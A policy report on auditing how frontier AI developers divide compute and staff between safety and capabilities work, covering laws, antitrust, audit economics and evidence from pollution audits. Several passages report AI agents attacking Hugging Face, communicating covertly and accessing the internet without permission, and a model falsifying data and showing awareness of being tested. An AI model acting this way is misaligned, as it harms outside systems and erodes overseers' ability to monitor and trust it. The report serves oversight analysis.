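| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force, but signing the Code is voluntary) | The EU's AI Office, which can appoint experts; outside evaluators test models | Documents on request, and the model | Yes, as a duty to provide "appropriate" resources | The European Commission can require changes, restrict a model or fine the developer |
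| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No audit access | Only if the developer's framework mentions them | No audit finding, but the state can sue over a broken framework or a false statement |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Designated or registered auditors, if a developer hires one | What the developer agrees to show | Only where compliance with state law depends on them | No automatic penalty for the developer |
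| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody | No audit access | Only if the framework mentions them | No audit finding, but the state can sue over violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An independent auditor the developer hires | At least enough to judge compliance and internal controls | Through the framework or the internal controls | A public summary; the attorney general can sue over violations |
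| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor or evaluator each company works with | Not specified | Not mentioned | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in the House) | An independent auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work | Indirectly, through governance and the authority of senior staff | Recommendations, fines for violations and, in an emergency, an order to stop |

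### Europe's duty to provide enough

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and document the compute used to train each model. The AI Office can ask for this documentation. The documentation covers the compute used to train particular models, which may be a small part of the developer's total, as it was at OpenAI in 2024.

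The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer must name the people responsible for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risk. The developer's management must also oversee the allocation of resources to these people, including staff, money, information and compute, in amounts appropriate to the risk. None of the American laws in the table has a comparable list of resources.

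Suppose a developer's AI agents set off 1,000 serious alerts a week, and the four people who monitor them can review only 400. The AI Office could reasonably conclude that the team needs ten people. The developer could hire six more while increasing its capabilities staff from 400 to 1,200. It would then have enough monitors, but the ratio of monitors to capabilities staff would have fallen from 1% to 0.83%. The Code therefore protects a minimum level of safety work but does not regulate how the developer divides its resources.

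Outside auditors also have a limited role in enforcing this minimum. The Code usually requires independent evaluators, but they test models, which they can do without seeing a staffing budget. It asks for external checks on the wider risk process only "as appropriate", so the AI Office would probably have to request the budgets itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so the Commission would have to judge Meta's resources under the Act's more general duties.

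### Three state laws with one audit requirement

The California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar except on audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Each requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

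SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. A developer could satisfy this by naming a safety committee and explaining whom it reports to, without disclosing the committee's budget. If the developer writes "at least 5% of compute will go to safety research" into its framework, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks that promise. The state would still need evidence of the breach, and SB 53 does not provide for an auditor to collect it.

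Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and to send them to the state.

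If a developer's framework promised 5% of its compute to safety, an Illinois auditor would have good grounds to ask for the job log. Without such a promise, she could still examine resources as part of the developer's internal controls. For example, if the framework requires tests before every release and two people have to run all of them, she could report that this control is likely to fail. But she would have no standard for judging how much compute goes to research on future risks.

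An auditor's other sources may include complaints from staff. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law's general requirements, and New York's law also rules out private lawsuits.

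### California's rules for auditors

California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. Under SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use these organisations. But if someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that met the recognised standards is relevant to the case, though it doesn't settle it, which gives a cautious developer some reason to pay for such an audit.

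SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The narrower definition would probably cover an audit of a promise about compute that a company made in its SB 53 framework, but might not cover an audit of a report on compute that it published voluntarily.

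AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Auditors must avoid any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It is unclear whether a consulting firm that also sells the developer's products, as Accenture does with Anthropic's, would meet this requirement. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version barred them from taking one for twelve months afterwards.

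### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

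The external auditor checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. It also gives auditors no stated right to see budgets. An auditor might discover that monitoring failed because the team ran out of GPUs, but if all the monitors worked, she would have no reason to ask how much compute alignment research received.

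The companies also promised to "empower" the internal team. A team without enough staff or chips is arguably not empowered, so a board that took the promise seriously could ask how many of each the team has, but no outsider could force the board to ask.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give auditors much stronger rights. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of its compliance with its framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess it continuously. OpenAI would meet the higher spending threshold on research and development compute alone, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 total about $13 billion.

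Under the bill, both kinds of auditor could access all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. But the bill does not require a developer to report how it divides its compute. Its definition of AI development spending combines training, security and evaluation in one total, which a developer could calculate exactly without separating spending on safety from spending on capabilities.

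Two other provisions could help an auditor examine resource decisions. The annual audit must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for the framework. The verifier must judge whether the company's governance and risk reduction are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a safety team asked for 500,000 GPU-hours to test a dangerous model and got 50,000, the verifier could call this a deficiency and recommend that the company provide the other 450,000.

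The developer would have fourteen days to say what it intended to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give the Commerce Department its opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not list refusing the recommendation as a violation, but hiding the refusal from the department could lead to a fine. The verifier would have a reason to ask for more compute when in doubt, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

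In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. In principle, this could include hiring more people to monitor the model, which is the closest any of these instruments comes to ordering a change in resources. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

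LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has pitched a rival draft with registered evaluators, under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a judge to get a model suspended. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft reasonable but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

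The original FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier audits, including the Illinois law. If Congress passed that version before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. An auditor of recursive self-improvement would probably need to know how much compute the developer's agents use for research, so the audits required by her version could cover a large part of a VCAD log.

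Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican lead sponsor, had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Adequacy, disclosure and orders

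A law could require a developer to have adequate safety resources, to disclose how it divides them, or to obey a regulator who tells it to change the division. A law can impose one of these duties without the others. Suppose a developer gives safety research 4% of its compute. Under an adequacy rule such as the EU Code's, whether that is enough depends on the model. Under a disclosure rule such as the proposed VCAD, the developer could cut the share to 2% as long as it reported the cut accurately. A regulator with power over allocation could tell it to restore the 4%.

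The EU has an adequacy rule but no public figure to check it against, so an outsider who suspects a breach has little evidence to show the AI Office. A disclosure rule alone would make the figure public without obliging anyone to act on it. None of the instruments in the table gives an auditor or regulator general power to set how a developer divides its compute and staff. The caps and floors proposed by the AI Futures Project and by Larsen and Dean would require new legislation.

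### When a false figure creates liability

No law prescribes how a developer must split its compute, but a developer can get into legal trouble for misleading people about the split. If it announced that 10% of last quarter's compute went to safety research when the true figure was 4%, several laws could apply.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and bans large ones from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that are likely to affect customers' decisions, for example if a hospital chose an AI supplier partly because of its safety record. Securities law also covers false statements that matter to investors, including investors in private companies, if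 the company made them knowingly or recklessly in connection with a sale of shares.

The securities claim would be hard to win, because investors might welcome a decision to give chips to a popular product instead of safety research. They would have a better case if the shortfall had led to an accident or a ban that reduced the value of their shares.

Whether a company's statement can be proved false also depends on its exact wording. OpenAI's 20% pledge was about the future, and failing to keep a promise does not prove that the company was lying when it made it. "We have given the team 20% so far" would have been a statement of fact. Courts usually treat "safety is our top priority" as too vague to be false. An undefined percentage is almost as safe for the company, because it can defend the figure by choosing another denominator.

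The fines may also be too small to deter a large developer. With a quarterly compute bill of $6 billion, about what reports suggested for Anthropic in the spring of 2026, the six missing percentage points would save the company $360 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers only its reports on new models, which don't have to mention resources. But if the 10% were in the company's framework, the company could be fined up to $1 million for each day of non-compliance, or up to $90 million over a 90-day quarter. That is 25% of what it saved.

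A company can also easily avoid liability for false statements by publishing no figure, so this liability works best alongside a duty to disclose and a fixed definition of what to count.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree on shares

If only one developer cuts its capabilities research, it may lose customers to rivals, so developers might prefer to cut together. Antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, regardless of motive.

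If two developers that each use 64% of their compute for capabilities research agreed to reduce that share to 15%, their customers would wait longer for better models, and neither company would have to worry that the other was pulling ahead. A court could see this as an agreement to stop competing on quality. The EU's competition rules are more explicit and prohibit agreements that limit or control "technical development" or investment.

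Competition authorities have twice acted against carmakers over agreements of this kind. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete fully on cleaning diesel exhaust. Both alleged agreements held back technology that protected the public. AI developers would have a more sympathetic reason for an agreement, because they would be holding back technology they consider dangerous.

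Safety may not be a sufficient justification for a compute cap under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe work. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers could reply that a compute cap is closer to an industry safety standard, which courts judge by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. No court appears to have decided the question for AI. A company that lost could owe its customers three times their damages.

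A company that sets its own cap has not made an agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait for new models without asking anyone. Publishing an audited compute report is also unilateral, but a statement such as "We will stay at 15% as long as our two main rivals do" looks like an invitation to make a deal. Frequent, detailed figures make a VCAD reassuring to rivals, but they could also help rivals police a secret deal. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing only totals for past periods and leaving the job logs with the auditor.

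If Congress set a cap, each company would be obeying a law rather than keeping a bargain with its competitors. The companies could even lobby for the cap together, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. A president's approval does not have the same effect as a statute. The White House accord avoids the problem because it has no terms on how much research anyone may do, but its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They can discuss how to audit a monitoring system at those meetings, but agreeing on next year's compute shares would expose them to the antitrust risks above unless Congress had exempted them.

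## How could an auditor who cannot give orders change a resource decision?

No law in force lets an auditor set a frontier developer's budget. She can affect it only by giving her findings to someone who can set it, or by leading executives to expect that she will.

### Why auditors advise and managers decide

Under the international code of ethics for professional accountants, an audit firm must not take on a management responsibility for a client it audits. The code's examples include setting strategy, hiring and dismissing staff, and deciding which of the firm's own recommendations the client should carry out. Under American securities rules, an accountant likewise no longer counts as independent once she acts as a manager of the client.

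Auditors are barred from giving orders because people tend to judge their own decisions leniently. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in January to devote 8% of its compute to safety, and in November an unmonitored agent breaks into another company's systems. The directors would want to know whether 8% was too little, but the auditor would be judging her own decision. The chief executive could also say that he had followed her instructions. And a developer would be slower to open its job logs to an outsider who could take away its chips.

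A company can ignore an auditor's advice. It may even gain from an audit it ignores, because it can tell the public that outsiders have audited it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation".

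The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The board can't order changes either, but the law requires the transportation secretary to answer each recommendation it makes to the Department of Transportation in writing within 90 days. A developer could accept a similar duty to reply without giving up control of its budget.

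An auditor shouldn't set the company's budget, because that would compromise the auditor's independence. But this doesn't mean the company should have the last word, since a separate regulator could act on the auditor's report.

### Findings that stay inside the company

An auditor can most easily change decisions that executives made without knowing the facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from security. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents were communicating. An auditor who had read both teams' records might have connected the two events.

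This route works only if the executives don't know about the problem and are willing to fix it. Executives usually know the size of the compute budget because they approve it. They are less likely to know that a safety team received much less compute than was approved, or that half the team has spent the spring on a product launch. This route would not have helped when OpenAI refused compute to its Superalignment team, because the executives had made those decisions themselves.

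If the chief executive knows about the audit's findings and does nothing, the auditor can take them to the board. She needs the right to send the directors her full report, not an executive's summary, and they need enough technical help to understand it. They also need power over the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. After that, OpenAI's board may hesitate to force a budget on him.

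A finding can also help safety staff in an internal dispute. When a head of safety asks for 1,000 GPUs, other managers can treat it as just another competing request. The request is harder to dismiss if an outsider has found that three required experiments can't run without those GPUs. But somebody senior has to make the argument, so a finding will have little effect if the relevant post is vacant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its AI safety teams had all recently left.

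### Findings that reach outsiders

Publicity can lead a company to look for problems it had missed. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation transcripts two days later and found incidents going back to April. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to spend staff time on this review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it.

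But a break-in is much easier to explain to the public than a safety share of 4%. To get attention, a resource auditor would probably have to connect the share to a broken promise or a danger that nobody had tested for. She would also need the right to publish.

Customers can put pressure on a developer if they can switch to a rival and the audit finding concerns the product they buy. A bank will care whether anyone monitors the agents that handle its data, but perhaps not whether the developer funds research on models that don't exist yet. An insurer could charge more for poor monitoring, but only if its policy covers the resulting damage and it has some basis for estimating the cost. Investors may push against safety work. If an audit shows that a company has moved chips from a profitable product to safety research, some of them will want the decision reversed.

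An audit can also reassure competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its rivals, so evidence that those rivals had also slowed down could matter to it. Lifland argues that verified disclosures would let companies credibly show how much of their compute goes to AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

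Rivals could rely on such reports only if the auditors measured every company in the same way and at about the same time. Auditing only one developer could make things worse by showing its competitors that now is a good time to overtake it. The companies would also have to comply with antitrust law.

The last route is through a regulator, which needs to receive the findings, have staff who understand them and have legal authority over the decision. At present, governments often rely on what companies choose to tell them. For example, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

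### When does it pay to move the chips?

An auditor's visit can change a budget before she finds anything, if executives expect a shortfall to cost them more than fixing it. In its simplest form, the condition is:

p × q × C > R

Here p is the chance that the auditor detects the shortfall, q is the chance that the finding reaches someone able and willing to impose a cost, C is that cost, and R is the cost of moving the resources.

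Suppose a developer promised its safety team 2,000 GPUs but provides only 1,000. Restoring the other 1,000 for a year takes 8.76 million GPU-hours, or about $18 million at $2 an hour. The auditor has an 80% chance of finding the shortfall. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the board acts and a further 30% chance that a customer or regulator acts after reading the published report, so q, the chance that someone acts on the finding, is 50%. If either response would cost the company $60 million, the expected cost of keeping the shortfall is 0.8 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $24 million, which is about $6 million more than the cost of restoring the GPUs.

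Suppose the company can redact the finding from the public report and the auditor can't disclose the redaction. The 30% chance of outside action disappears, and q falls to 20%. The expected cost is now $9.6 million, so the company saves money by leaving the team short. The loss would have to rise from $60 million to more than $112 million to deter the company at the same chances.

A narrower redaction right weakens the audit's influence less. Suppose the auditor can publish her conclusion that the company broke its promise, but not the number of GPUs. Outsiders still learn of the breach, but they may assume the shortfall was small and impose a loss of only $50 million. The board would still impose the full $60 million, so the expected cost is 0.8 × (0.2 × $60 million + 0.3 × $50 million), or $21.6 million. Restoring the GPUs is still cheaper. If the board gets the full text, the audit can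 also still influence the decision from inside the company.

The condition compares fixing the shortfall with doing nothing, but a company has other options, such as relabelling capabilities jobs as safety. Suppose this costs $1 million and reduces the chance of detection from 80% to 30%. Even without any redaction, the expected total cost is then $10 million (0.3 × 0.5 × $60 million, plus the $1 million), which is less than the cost of fixing the shortfall or leaving it visible. The auditor would need at least a 57% chance of detecting the relabelling to make fixing the shortfall the cheapest option.

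The costs also have to fall on the people who decide. A vice-president whose bonus depends on the next release may accept a $60 million risk to the company to keep 1,000 GPUs on her project. But the safety research may also benefit the company, for example by preventing an expensive accident, which lowers the real cost of funding it.

Large reallocations are much harder to deter. A developer with a quarterly compute bill of $6 billion that had to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15% would have to move $2.9 billion of compute a quarter. If it got nothing in return, and p and q were still 80% and 50%, the threatened loss would have to exceed $7.3 billion. In practice it could sell some of that compute to customers, but it might also lose ground to rivals. 80,000 Hours points out that a pause sets a developer back further as AI does more of the research, because a rival's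 automated researchers could do several months' work in one month. Reassuring competitors could help, because it reduces what a developer loses by moving the resources and doesn't depend on punishing anyone.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI moved compute and staff towards safety in the weeks when outsiders were investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's own posts give enough dates to check whether the investigation prompted the move.

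| Date in 2026 | METR and Redwood researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 July | | Connects the attack to its agents and discloses its involvement |
| 29–31 July | First visit | |
| 5–6 August | Second visit, after a first private report | |
| 7 August | | Determines that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, after a second private report | |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week training pause and wider monitoring |
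| 26 August | Publish their report | Publishes its own report and says it has redirected staff to security, safety and alignment |

OpenAI announced the pause eight days before the public report, so the report can't have caused it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped the riskiest use of its frontier models in research clusters immediately after the incident. That was before any of the outside researchers had arrived.

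The private reports could have had some influence on the reallocation, since OpenAI had received two of them by mid-August. But neither OpenAI nor METR attributes the change to the investigation, which covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them were out of scope, so METR's report doesn't evaluate how OpenAI allocates compute or staff.

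OpenAI gives two other reasons, the incident itself and Astra's hacking ability, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards to journalists as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". She also reports that its Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. Public pressure was growing too, since several prominent safety experts had signed a letter calling for coordinated pacing. The incident probably made the changes more urgent, but OpenAI might have made some of them for Astra anyway.

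The changes took compute and time. The 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. If the monitored work took 30% of the company's chips, monitoring would take another 6%. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller tests.

The outside researchers changed one small allocation. They told OpenAI that their data was incomplete and asked for more capacity to analyse it. OpenAI invited them back twice, expanded their set of transcripts from about 285 to 1,300, and raised their limit for running its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had reason to cooperate because the report would otherwise have had to describe larger gaps in the evidence. A resource auditor could use the same method by listing in her draft every record she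 requested but did not receive.

OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover what would matter most to an auditor who cannot give orders, which is whether anyone had asked for the compute to monitor those evaluations and who had refused. If nobody had asked, the failure had more to do with planning than with the budget.

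### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the company's response to incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic itself describes a different order of events.

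Anthropic says its security team began a company-wide effort in early April because Mythos, its most capable model, had become an attractive target for thieves and employees were using many more autonomous agents. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product engineers and some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

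If those dates are right, the July incidents can't have caused the move. Nor can METR's review of the incidents, which Anthropic was still planning at the end of August. The best explanation is the company's own plan. But Anthropic published this account after the incidents, when it had a reason to show that it had already taken security seriously. An auditor could check the account against calendars, project records and code contributions from April.

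The incidents did lead to other changes at Anthropic, which paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

Some of the 150 engineers presumably made Anthropic's models harder to steal, but others may have spent months keeping its services online, so an auditor should not count all of them as safety researchers. The case still shows how quickly a developer can move people when a team has permission to override other priorities. An outside auditor doesn't have that permission, so she needs someone like the head of security to act on her findings.

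### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first model with Critical cyber capabilities. 80,000 Hours says that testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. If so, this would be a clear case of a company overriding outside advice.

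OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had three days to test the model for deception and sabotage, with high-volume access for two of them. Astra rarely misbehaved; in one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But it often said in its reasoning that it was being tested, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

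Apollo was therefore judging the strength of its own tests, and the card doesn't report that Apollo advised OpenAI to delay the release. The UK's AI Security Institute, the other outside group that tested Astra's alignment, had more specific concerns. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they explicitly ruled out internet access. The institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research in its unprompted tests, but warned that its tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour.

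OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it was confident in releasing Astra because its own tests showed the new model was more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. This resolves only part of Apollo's doubt, because Astra could be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and still not be safe enough. A longer test with better disguised tasks might have resolved more of it, but would probably have delayed the release.

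OpenAI did add a safeguard that, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), would monitor all outside customers' use of Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". The system card says that this safeguard was based on OpenAI's internal monitoring and that the company's internal use of Astra had shaped its safeguards. OpenAI had announced the internal monitoring in August, so there is little reason to think that Apollo's three-day test led to the extra compute.

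Apollo's finding reached the people deciding on the release, but most outsiders could read it only on the day the model came out, too late for a customer or journalist to press for more testing. Without giving a tester control over the release, a developer could agree beforehand that if the tester calls the evidence inconclusive, she gets another two weeks or the board has to explain in writing why not.

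### Following up through internal audit

A year may pass between an outside auditor's visits, so someone inside the company has to check whether it follows her advice in the meantime. Companies commonly use an internal audit function for this. Gomez and colleagues describe it as a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves the plan.

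The Institute of Internal Auditors' professional standards require internal auditors to confirm that management has carried out agreed recommendations. If the chief audit executive thinks management has accepted a risk that is too high for the company, and she can't resolve this with senior executives, she has to tell the board rather than fix the problem herself.

Suppose an outside auditor recommends restoring 1,000 GPUs to a safety team, and management agrees to do so by 1 July. The company's internal auditor records the recommendation, the deadline and the executive responsible. On 1 July she checks the scheduler and finds that the team has received only 700. The executive explains that a product launch needed the other 300. She reports this to the board, which can tell the chief executive to provide the missing 300 or record in its minutes that it accepts the shortfall. A month later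 she checks again, in case the team's allocation has fallen further.

An annual follow-up would be too slow for a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between checks. They list quarterly reviews, rapid ad hoc reviews and continuous auditing as alternatives. The internal auditor could use the job log to check compute continuously and interview staff every quarter.

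The auditor also needs enough technical knowledge to tell when a capabilities project has been labelled as safety work. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal chief audit executive could work with outside specialists, giving them different levels of access to sensitive information. The specialists could classify projects from redacted descriptions, while the executive kept the model names and total compute figures inside the company.

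Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice already have a reason to set up something like an internal audit department. The code requires them to assign responsibility for providing assurance to the board, or an equivalent body, about how they manage systemic risk. But it lets them decide how to organise the work, so a signatory could comply without such a department.

The internal auditor remains an employee, and Gomez and colleagues cite concern about keeping her independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. It would help if the board, rather than the chief executive, decided her pay and whether to dismiss her, but that won't be enough if the directors always side with the chief executive. In that case, the outside auditor could ask for the full list of recommendations at the next visit and publish how many were overdue, unless the company had reserved the right to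 redact the number.

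## What have audits changed in other fields?

No outside auditor appears to have examined how a frontier developer divides its compute and staff, so evidence about what such an audit might change has to come from other fields. Randomised experiments on pollution audits in India and road audits in Indonesia give the best evidence, because they can separate the effect of an audit from other causes. American nursing homes are the closest case for staffing. The US Congress's audit office and the nuclear industry's peer reviews show what advisers can achieve when they cannot order changes, although neither has a comparison group.

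### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. For most of them, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor.

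Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

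The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
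- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously, with 73% just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

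In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors. When an AI developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator's good reputation elsewhere may not keep its report on that developer unbiased.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings varied between plants). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

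Yet the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, partly because many plants were so far above it. For one common measure of organic waste in water, readings at plants whose waste water got no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would take the average to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

The other reason is that the regulator rarely punished small breaches severely. Closure warnings and power cuts made up fewer than 10% of its actions when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but more than 70% when a plant was more than ten times over. The dirtiest plants therefore risked the most from an honest report, and they were the ones that cleaned up. An AI regulator could get a similar result. If it set a 5% minimum for safety research but punished only companies below 1%, accurate audits might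 move a developer from 0.5% to 2% and leave another at 4%.

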